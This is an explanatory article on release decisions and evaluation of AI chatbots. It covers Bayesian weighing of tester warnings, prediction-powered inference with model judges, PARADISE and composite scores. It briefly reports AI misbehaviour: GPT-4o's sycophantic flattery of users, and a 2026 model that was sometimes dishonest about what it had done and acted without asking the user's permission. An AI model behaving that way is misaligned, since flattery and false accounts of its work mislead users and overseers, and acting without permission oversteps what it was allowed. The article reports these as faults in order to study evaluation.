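OpenAI promised several changes after the rollback. It would:

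- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and problems of personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B results are good
- add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests
- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing
- let interested users try some models in an optional "alpha" phase before release
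- test more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles for their behaviour
- announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. He had the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, so nobody can tell how seriously it should have taken their unease.

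### How much should one expert's warning count?

Bayes' rule shows how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is a fault / chance of the evidence if there isn't)

Suppose 5% of a company's updates have a serious fault, and expert testers raise a warning about half of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. A warning is then five times as likely for a faulty update as for a sound one. It raises the odds of a fault from 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, to 5 × 0.053, or 0.26, which is a probability of about 21%.

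Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 2,000 updates, 100 are faulty and 1,900 are sound. The testers warn about 50 of the faulty ones and 190 of the sound ones, so 50 of the 240 warnings, or 21%, are correct.

How much a good A/B result should then reassure the company depends on how users react to the fault. In the table, 80% of sound updates do well in the A/B test.

| How users react to the fault | Faulty updates that do well in the A/B test | Probability of a fault after a warning and a good A/B result |
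|---|---|---|
| They dislike it | 20% | 6% |
| They don't notice it | 80% | 21% |
| They like it | 90% | 23% |

Suppose testers report a fault in a chatbot, but the chatbot does well in an A/B test with users. Users dislike crashes, so if the testers reported crashing, the good result is strong evidence that they were wrong. If they reported flattery, the good result is slightly more likely if the chatbot does flatter users than if it doesn't, so the company should become a little more worried that the testers were right.

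The decision also depends on the costs. Suppose that releasing a faulty update costs ten times as much as needlessly delaying a sound one. If *p* is the probability of a fault, releasing has an expected cost of 10 × *p* and blocking has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − *p*). Blocking is cheaper when

10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/11, or about 9%

At a 21% chance of a fault, releasing the update has an expected loss of 2.1 and blocking it 0.79, so the company should block it even though the update is probably fine. Before the warning, when the chance was 5%, releasing was the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.5 against 0.95 for blocking. If delay does the same harm whether or not there is a fault, the threshold for blocking is 10% instead of 9%, which doesn't change either decision.

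The result depends more on the starting figure. If only 1% of updates have a serious fault, the same warning raises the probability to just under 5%, and the company should release the update. The calculation for the A/B results also assumes that testers' warnings are unrelated to users' approval within each group of updates, faulty and sound. That would be wrong if testers had seen the A/B results first and become more reluctant to object.

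### False alarms

In this example, 190 of the 240 warnings are false. Blocking an update after every warning is still better than ignoring all the warnings, because the needless delays do 190 units of harm, whereas releasing the 50 faulty updates would do 500. But users would wait longer for 190 sound updates, some of which might fix other problems, and developers would soon resent the testers.

Running a targeted test after each warning is usually better than automatically blocking or releasing the update. Suppose the test fails 90% of faulty updates and 10% of sound ones. Of the 240 updates with a warning, it would fail 45 faulty and 19 sound ones. The company would then delay 19 sound updates and release five faulty ones, at a cost of 19 and 50 units respectively, or 69 in total, plus the cost of the tests. This is 121 units less than blocking after every warning, so testing is worthwhile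 if it costs less than about half a unit per update. An update that passes has a 3% probability of being faulty, well below the threshold for blocking.

Warnings lose their value if testers issue them too freely. If testers objected to 30% of sound updates instead of 10%, a warning would raise the probability of a fault only to 8%, and the company would do better to ignore it than to block the update. Testers who know that their warnings can stop a release might also withhold some for fear of being wrong, and so let more faults through.

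Giving many people a veto has a similar effect. If five testers each independently object to 10% of sound updates, at least one will object to 41% of them. Requiring two objections reduces this to 8%. If each tester notices half of the faulty updates, two or more would still object to 81% of those. Testers who work together are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but it helps if they write down their verdicts before they talk.

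### Vetoes, averages and rules made in advance

Six questions and a few estimated probabilities leave plenty of room for judgement, which someone who wants to release a system could use to reach the answer they want. An evaluator can nearly always find a flaw in an unwelcome result, such as a small sample or an imperfect questionnaire, and accept a welcome one without checking it. Evaluators can also explain away any conflict by saying that the two methods measure different things. *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a Breathlessness Intervention Service*, a trial in which the interviews were more favourable than the quantitative results, used Moffatt and colleagues' six lines of inquiry and concluded that the findings were complementary. That conclusion may well be right, but a team that hoped for a positive result would have reached it too.

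The best protection is to write down the rules before anyone sees the results. The housing charity might decide to rely on the lawyers' verdict for questions of law and on the survey for whether tenants find the chatbot pleasant to use, and to let neither override the other. It should also commit to asking all six questions about favourable results as well as unfavourable ones.

Rules also have to state which qualities can compensate for one another. Suppose the charity scores its chatbot out of 10 and gives it 9 for the test set, 9 for satisfaction and 3 for deadlines. The average is 7, which would pass if the pass mark were 6.5, but the chatbot fails if there is a separate minimum of 8 for deadlines. A separate minimum makes sense where a high score on one quality doesn't undo the harm from a low score on another, as when a tenant has a pleasant conversation but misses a deadline. For speed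 and politeness, an average with weights chosen in advance is more reasonable, because most tenants would accept a slightly slower chatbot that is much more polite.

Rules set in advance can't cover every fault. OpenAI had no sycophancy test, so it couldn't have set a minimum score for one. But it could have had a general rule about warnings, for example that two testers can pause a release for three days while someone designs a test for whatever worries them. The rule could also require anyone who overrides a warning to give written reasons, and someone other than the product's own managers to approve them. If the company records each warning and what happened later, it can use its own figure instead of guessing that a warning is five times as likely when there is a fault as when there isn't.

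OpenAI cancelled a model release in September 2026 because of poor results on particular qualities. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that the model had improved in being less lazy about tasks, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and having it persist through difficulties. Averaging the results might have concealed these failings.

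The decision is only partial evidence that OpenAI has kept its 2025 promise. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, so the company had measurements to rely on. OpenAI faced a harder case with GPT-4o, where the numbers were good and only the testers' impressions were bad.

Comparing a new version with its predecessor can also set too low a standard. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version of GPT-4o OpenAI restored in April 2025 was among those its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. A rule that blocks only updates worse than the current version would have let the restored version stay.

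Someone also has to have the power to block a release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The company bears all the losses from a delay, while users and others bear much of the harm from a faulty release. In the Bayesian example, if the company counted only a fifth of that harm, it would treat a faulty release as twice as bad as a delay instead of ten times as bad. Its threshold for blocking would rise from 9% to 33%, and it would release the update despite the testers' 21%.

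## When results can be combined into one estimate

Results can be combined into one estimate when they measure the same thing. If a model judge and a panel of lawyers both grade whether answers are correct, at least one is wrong whenever they disagree, and statistical methods can combine their grades into a better estimate of the share of correct answers. If users rate their satisfaction and lawyers rate accuracy, the two ratings can differ and both be right, so there is no single true value to estimate. To reach a yes-or-no release decision from those ratings, the evaluator has to decide how much satisfaction is worth giving up for more accuracy.

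### Correcting a cheap score with a few human labels

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's conversations human reviewers would pass. A model judge reads 10,000 conversations and passes 80%. The company then draws 200 more at random from the same logs and has both the reviewers and the judge assess them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that in this situation the human labels alone give an imprecise estimate because there are so few, while the judge's verdicts alone give a biased one. Averaging the two estimates would only halve the bias.

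Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the small sample to measure the judge's bias and then removes it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the formula, which in words is:

estimate = judge's average on the large sample + average of (human − judge) on the small sample

If the reviewers' pass rate on the 200 conversations is 6 points lower than the judge's, the estimate is 80% minus 6 points, or 74%.

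The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, has one part from each sample. The judge's verdicts are 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the differences between human and judge have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is

√(0.16/10,000 + 0.30²/200) = 0.022

The human labels alone would have a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26/200), or 0.031. Without the judge, the company would need about 413 human labels to reach 0.022, so using the judge has roughly the same effect as doubling the 200 labels. The 95% interval shrinks from 6.1 points either way to 4.2. The judge's own estimate of 80% is wrong, even though its margin is only 0.8 points.

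The combined estimate is more precise because the differences between the judge's and the reviewers' verdicts vary less than the reviewers' verdicts do. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, which means that the judge and the reviewers disagree on only about 9% of conversations. Having the judge read more conversations hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would lower the standard error only to 0.021.

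A poor judge can make plain PPI worse than using the human labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

estimate = human average on the small sample + λ × (judge's average on the large sample − judge's average on the small sample)

Suppose the reviewers passed 76% of the 200 conversations and the judge passed 82%. Since the judge passed only 80% of the large sample, the 200 were probably a little easier than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate falls from 76% to 74%, as before. The judge has no influence when λ = 0, so the estimate stays at 76%. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) explain in *AutoEval Done Right* that with the best λ and enough data, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. Here the best λ is about 0.8, which makes the estimate as precise as one from about 443 human labels.

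### What the correction assumes

The small sample has to represent the large one. Suppose a fifth of conversations are complicated, and the judge's pass rate is 22 points too high on those and 2 points too high on the rest. The average bias is 0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 2, or 6 points. If the company mostly labels conversations that users complained about, and 60% of those are complicated, it will measure a bias of 14 points and report 66% instead of 74%. The confidence interval would not account for this error. Boyeau and colleagues offer a version that adjusts for differences between the samples, but the simplest protection is to randomly choose which conversations to label.

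PPI also assumes the human labels are correct. If reviewers overlook missing deadlines, the corrected estimate will not account for them either, however many conversations the judge reads. The company also must not use the same 200 labels to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on those conversations than on the other 10,000.

Finally, each system needs its own correction. Suppose the judge passes 80% of chatbot A's conversations and 77% of chatbot B's, but overstates A's pass rate by 6 points and gets B's right. The true figures are 74% and 77%, so B is better. If the company measures the bias on A and subtracts 6 points from both, it gets 74% and 71%, and wrongly picks A.

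Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this with real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Fiedler then applied an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which uses the rates at which a judge recognises right and wrong answers. With one set of rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. This estimate was further from the truth than the raw one, and its interval wrongly ruled out Gemma being the more accurate model.

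On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the judge scored 0.38 at assessing Qwen's answers but only 0.09 at assessing Gemma's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but the interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, still missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each system, and making weaker claims when those rates are poor instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most pleasing result.

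### How many labels the judge saves

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, tried the same idea before model judges were common. They used control variates, a standard technique for reducing random error in simulations, to combine word-overlap and sentence-similarity metrics with human judgements of summaries and answers to questions. The metrics saved only 7% to 13% of the human labels. Chaganty and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method could guarantee a larger saving from the same information, which depends on two quantities:

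gain = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average human judgement of a reply, and γ is the variance caused by disagreement among annotators divided by the variance in quality between replies. A gain of 2 means half as many labels are enough. If annotators never disagreed, γ would be 0 and a correlation of about 0.71 would give a gain of 2. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric could not give a gain above 2. With the same γ, a correlation of 0.5 gives a gain of 2/1.75, or 1.14, which saves about 12% of the labels.

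Less noisy labels can therefore help as much as a better metric. When annotators corrected each summary instead of rating it, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. But correcting a summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for rating one, and how much editing a summary needs is a different quality from the overall impression it makes.

Model judges do somewhat better. Boyeau and colleagues used 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models and found that judges increased the effective number of human votes by 20% to 35%, depending on the judge. At that rate, 200 human votes combined with a judge's ratings are as informative as 240 to 270 human votes alone.

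Dorner and colleagues proved that when the judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than twice their number, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. The gain also stayed below two when GPT-4 judged the six models in MT-Bench. On MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, it exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. These judges are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on the generation of models. The limit rises when judging is easier than the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could make each label worth up to four. In the invented example, a gain slightly above two was possible because the judge misjudges 9% of conversations while the chatbot fails 26%.

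High agreement with people doesn't guarantee any saving, because it may be due to chance. If reviewers pass 90% of conversations, a judge that passes a random 90% has no overall bias and will agree with them about 82% of the time. But its verdicts contain no information about which conversations are good, so the company gains nothing from them.

A newer judge doesn't remove the need for correction either. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of about 55,000 human choices between chatbot replies. It proposes training a classifier to predict which comparisons the judge and people will agree on, and using the judge's verdicts only for those.

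Public voting sites often choose which models to compare next based on earlier votes, so frequently shown pairs have too much influence on the ranking. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, correct for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would choose that pair. In simulations, their method cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision. They also prove that unless the judge is perfect, the site has to keep choosing some comparisons at random. Making better use of votes would help because rankings can be imprecise. In October 2026, for example, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

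### PARADISE

PPI needs one measure that defines the right answer. When evaluators want to combine task success, speed and the number of misunderstandings, no measure has that role, and they need weights instead. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed finding the weights by asking which qualities go with satisfied users. Their formula for spoken dialogue systems is

performance = α × N(task success) − [w₁ × N(cost 1) + w₂ × N(cost 2) + …]

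Costs are quantities that should be low in a good conversation, such as elapsed time or the number of turns spent repairing a misunderstanding. N normalises each value by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that seconds and success rates are on the same scale. The weights α, w₁ and w₂ come from a regression that finds the combination of success and costs that best predicts users' satisfaction ratings.

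To measure task success, evaluators give each user a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, and check whether the system and the user exchanged the right cities and times. They express the result as kappa, which makes easy and hard tasks more comparable.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on 16 users of two train-timetable systems. System A asks callers to confirm each item separately. System B builds the confirmation into its next question, as in "At which time do you want to leave from Turin?"

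| Average per conversation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success (kappa) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances spent on repairs | 27 | 10 |
| All utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| User satisfaction | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. It dropped the total number of utterances, which added little because its correlation with repairs was 0.91. System A succeeded more often than System B but scored lower. When the weights are converted back into the original units, A's advantage in task success offsets about three repair utterances, but A needed 17 more than B. With only 16 users, the difference in performance was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

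Once evaluators have the weights, they can predict satisfaction from logs without running another survey. They can also score part of a conversation, for example to compare two ways of correcting a misheard city. The weights may not work for another system, however. Deriu and colleagues describe tests on three real systems, for email, voice dialling and train schedules, in which the predictions transferred much better to the train system than to the dialling one. The method also failed to distinguish between groups of users. According to Fellows and colleagues, researchers now use PARADISE mainly as a baseline for newer methods, because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

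### Satisfaction as the final standard

Walker and colleagues assume that the overall goal of a dialogue system is to be usable, and researchers had often used satisfaction ratings as an indicator of usability. The ratings also provide an outside standard for setting the weights. Without one, evaluators would have to invent the weights, and two evaluators could invent different ones.

But the regression can only give weight to what users notice, so a PARADISE score for the housing chatbot would give omitted deadlines almost no weight. Adding the lawyers' verdicts as another input wouldn't help, because they wouldn't predict satisfaction. Task success can also get little weight, since it often correlates only weakly with satisfaction.

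A PARADISE score also can't independently confirm a survey, because it predicts how users would rate the system. Agreement between the score and users' ratings shows that the prediction works, not that the system is good.

Satisfaction is a reasonable standard when users can judge the result for themselves and bear the consequences, as with a chatbot that suggests films. For other systems, evaluators could keep the regression but replace satisfaction with another outcome. The charity might use whether tenants responded to their landlord in time, if it could find out. The weights would then show which features of a conversation are associated with meeting the deadline, though not which ones cause it.

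### The Alexa Prize

In the Alexa Prize, Amazon randomly connected users of its voice assistant to chat systems from 16 teams. For *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues had millions of conversations and hundreds of thousands of user ratings. They wanted a finer measure than the ratings because people in five small studies gave several systems the same score but still had a clear order of preference.

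They tried three ways of combining about ten measures, including user ratings, the share of incoherent responses, conversation length and the range of topics:

- **Stack ranking** ranks the systems on each measure and adds up the ranks, with or without weights. It can exaggerate differences that are within the margin of error.
- **Winners circle** takes the two systems with the best user ratings as the benchmark. On each measure, a system gets one point if it is within the margin of error of those two, and none otherwise.
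- **Confidence bands** works in the same way, but uses the two best systems on each separate measure as the benchmark.

The combined score had a correlation of 0.66 with user ratings, even though those ratings were among its inputs. Several single measures correlated more strongly, including ratings of how engaging a conversation was (0.93), the share of incoherent responses (−0.88) and median duration (0.81). The combined score probably did worse because it counted a point for a large vocabulary as much as a point for coherence, although vocabulary size had a correlation of only 0.07 with user ratings.

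Venkatesh and colleagues present the combined score as a possible substitute for user ratings, but the share of incoherent responses alone would have been a better substitute. If the score was meant to reward things that users overlook, such as breadth of topics, a moderate correlation with their ratings isn't a failure. But then agreement with user ratings can't be used to judge the score, and the choice of equal weights needs a justification.

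Their sample table also shows that systems with the same total can have very different strengths. Of two systems with four points each, one is among the best for user ratings and coherence but covers few topics, while the other covers many topics in depth but does badly on ratings and coherence. The two systems would need almost opposite changes to improve.

Combining metrics with learned weights can predict people's ratings better than weighting them equally. Choi, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Multiple Metrics for Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Conversations*, trained a model that changes the weights of six metrics from one reply to the next. Compared with the best single metric, it improved the correlation with people's overall ratings by 9.9% on one dataset and 5.0% on another. These gains are modest, and the test sets had only 50 replies each, although Choi and colleagues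 repeated the test with 15 random splits. They also cite earlier work in which averaging the raw scores made predictions worse, partly because the metrics use different scales.

### How weights reverse a ranking

Which of Walker and colleagues' two timetable systems scores higher depends on the weights given to task success and repairs. After normalisation, System A is 0.24 above average on task success and 0.69 above average on repairs, which count against it. System B is below average on both by the same amounts.

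| Weights | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success 0.40, repairs 0.78 | 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44 | 0.44 | B |
| Success 0.80, repairs 0.20 | 0.80 × 0.24 − 0.20 × 0.69 = 0.05 | −0.05 | A |

Both rows use the same systems and the same measurements. System A scores higher whenever the weight on success is more than about 2.8 times the weight on repairs. Publishing that threshold is more useful than publishing either score, because a railway that thinks a wrong departure time is far worse than a tedious call can see which system to choose.

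Normalisation can also reverse a ranking, even when the weights are fixed. Suppose chatbot C is 10 points more accurate than chatbot D, the standard deviation of accuracy among the systems compared is 5 points, and D is one standard deviation ahead on satisfaction. With equal weights, C wins because it leads by two standard deviations on accuracy and trails by one on satisfaction. If the evaluator adds some very inaccurate systems, the standard deviation of accuracy might rise to 20 points. C's lead in accuracy would then be only half a standard deviation, and D would win if the spread in satisfaction stayed the same. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the scale in advance, for example by deciding that 10 points of accuracy are worth half a point of satisfaction.

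### When to report separate scores

If one system is better on every quality, it ranks first under any positive weights, so a composite score adds nothing. When the systems have different strengths, a composite is useful if one organisation has to make one choice, has agreed on the weights before seeing the results, and would accept a loss on one quality in exchange for a gain on another. A team that compares dozens of minor versions every week may need such a score to decide which ones to examine more closely.

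A profile, which lists each score with its margin of error, is better than a combined score when readers have different priorities. A hospital and a games company might be choosing from the same chatbots, and no single ranking would suit them both. A profile is also better when developers need to know what to fix, and when failure on one quality is serious enough that the quality needs its own minimum score. Evaluators can still use PPI within a profile. The charity could have a model judge check thousands of answers for missing deadlines, correct the result with a random sample that its lawyers have read, and report the corrected result next to the satisfaction rating without adding the two together.
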